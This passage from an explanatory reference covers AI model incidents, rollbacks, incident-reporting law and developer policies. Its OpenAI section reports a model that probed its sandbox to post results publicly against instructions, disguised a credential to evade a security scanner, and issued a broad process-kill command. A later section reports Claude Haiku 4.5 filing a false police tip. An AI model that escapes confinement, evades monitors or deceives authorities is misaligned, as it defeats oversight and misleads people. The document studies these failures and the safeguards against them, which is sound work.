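According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company kept monitoring for five days after it reported all the causes under control, and closed the incident on 17 September.

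### A pause inside OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI has also paused a model that was not available to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it took actions that staff had not allowed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat service. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to confine it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another case, it disguised a password-like credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

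OpenAI doesn't say how many such incidents it saw before the pause or how long the pause lasted. It compared the model with earlier ones, which usually gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so even a few incidents are strong evidence of a change. The incidents were also much easier to detect than they would be in public use, because the company was monitoring the model's work and, in the second case, the model had written explicitly in its comments and recorded reasoning that it was evading the scanner.

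Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

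To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, but gives no numbers. It judged every missed action to be low severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating seems to depend on that lucky timeout, and another reviewer could have rated the command by the damage it would have done. The test also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

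By July, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access returned. However, the pause could not undo the public post. OpenAI closed it quickly, but others had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited it.

### Decisions since October 2026

No company appears to have withdrawn a public model in October or November 2026 because of failure reports, but several decisions from those months are relevant to how companies weigh such evidence.

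On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. If both scores have the standard error that OpenAI gives for the new one, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

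OpenAI released the update anyway. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the model free users had in August, so whether the error rate had risen depended on which earlier version it was compared with. A rollback would also have brought back the longer, more flattering answers.

Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that OpenAI is retiring GPT-5.6 while it introduces GPT-6.2, which some users consider worse. The replacement was planned and had nothing to do with safety, but a company can't quickly roll back to a retired version unless it keeps that version ready to run. The complaints also show that users may protest the removal of a model they like, whatever its failure rate.

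Some incidents have led developers to change a model's training instead of withdrawing it. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident 12 weeks later, on 9 October, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

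Companies have been more willing to hold a model back before release. In late September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

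Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Holding back a new model is expensive for the company, but it doesn't break anything customers have already built, so less evidence is needed to justify it than a rollback.

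### What the law requires

The three laws most relevant to failures after release are the EU AI Act (2024), the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025). None sets a number of failures at which a company must restrict or withdraw a model.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Threshold for the number of failures | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
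| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One serious incident | None | Report within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | One serious incident | None | Report without undue delay |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, trend reporting | A statistically significant increase in less serious incidents | The manufacturer chooses the method | Report the trend |
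| California | One critical safety incident | None | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report even a single death or other serious incident once it has established that the system caused it or that a causal link is reasonably likely. A statistical alarm would not trigger this duty by itself.

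The Act also requires these providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime. A provider that has reason to think a system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. The Act doesn't set a number of failures that would show a system breaks those requirements. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

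The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category that roughly covers the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident.

The Medical Device Regulation, which covers AI software that counts as a medical device, comes closest to the methods in this reference. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects that could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers must compare the incidents with the frequency they had foreseen for a stated period, and must specify the statistical method and the observation period in advance.

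The regulation leaves the significance level to the manufacturer and doesn't mention repeated looks at the data. In the running example, a single 5% test on day 10 would find a significant increase at 16 reports, whereas the 20-day MaxSPRT plan would require 20. Article 88 appears to permit either choice, so two manufacturers that chose differently would report at quite different times. The manufacturer then has to report only the trend, and the authority may require action.

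The numerical thresholds in California's law describe the size of a harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers of the largest models must report harm that results from such a risk. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Of the four cases, OpenAI's internal pause comes closest to this definition, while GPT-4o's flattery would fall far short of it regardless of how many users it affected.

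Duties triggered by a single serious incident suit a case like Fable 5 better than they suit a gradual decline. Claude's three faults made many answers slightly worse, but none of those answers would normally count as a serious incident.

### What the companies' own policies require

No AI developer appears to have published a sequential rollback rule for a model that specifies the statistic, the alarm threshold, the false alarm rate and the action to take after an alarm. Companies may use such rules internally.

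The safety frameworks that AI developers publish set thresholds mainly for what a model can do, which does not show how often it fails users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrate on severe risks from powerful capabilities.

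Anthropic has proposed something closer to a rule for acting on reports. After the Fable 5 suspension, it began drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
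- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

Anthropic answered the first question by testing eight other models. The company promises to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe class of bypass as soon as it confirms the severity, but it gives no score at which it would suspend a model.

Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit bypasses through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Both steps should increase the share of bypasses that reach the company, so a rise in submissions after July 2026 would be weak evidence that the safeguards had worsened.

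The published commitments for ordinary failures are qualitative. After the three faults of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It did not say how large a drop in evaluation results would lead to a rollback.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In October 2026 it released the GPT-6 Luna update, which made more factual errors than the version it replaced. The shorter and less flattering answers may have justified the extra errors, but outsiders can't check whether the release was consistent with OpenAI's commitment because the commitment set no numerical limit.
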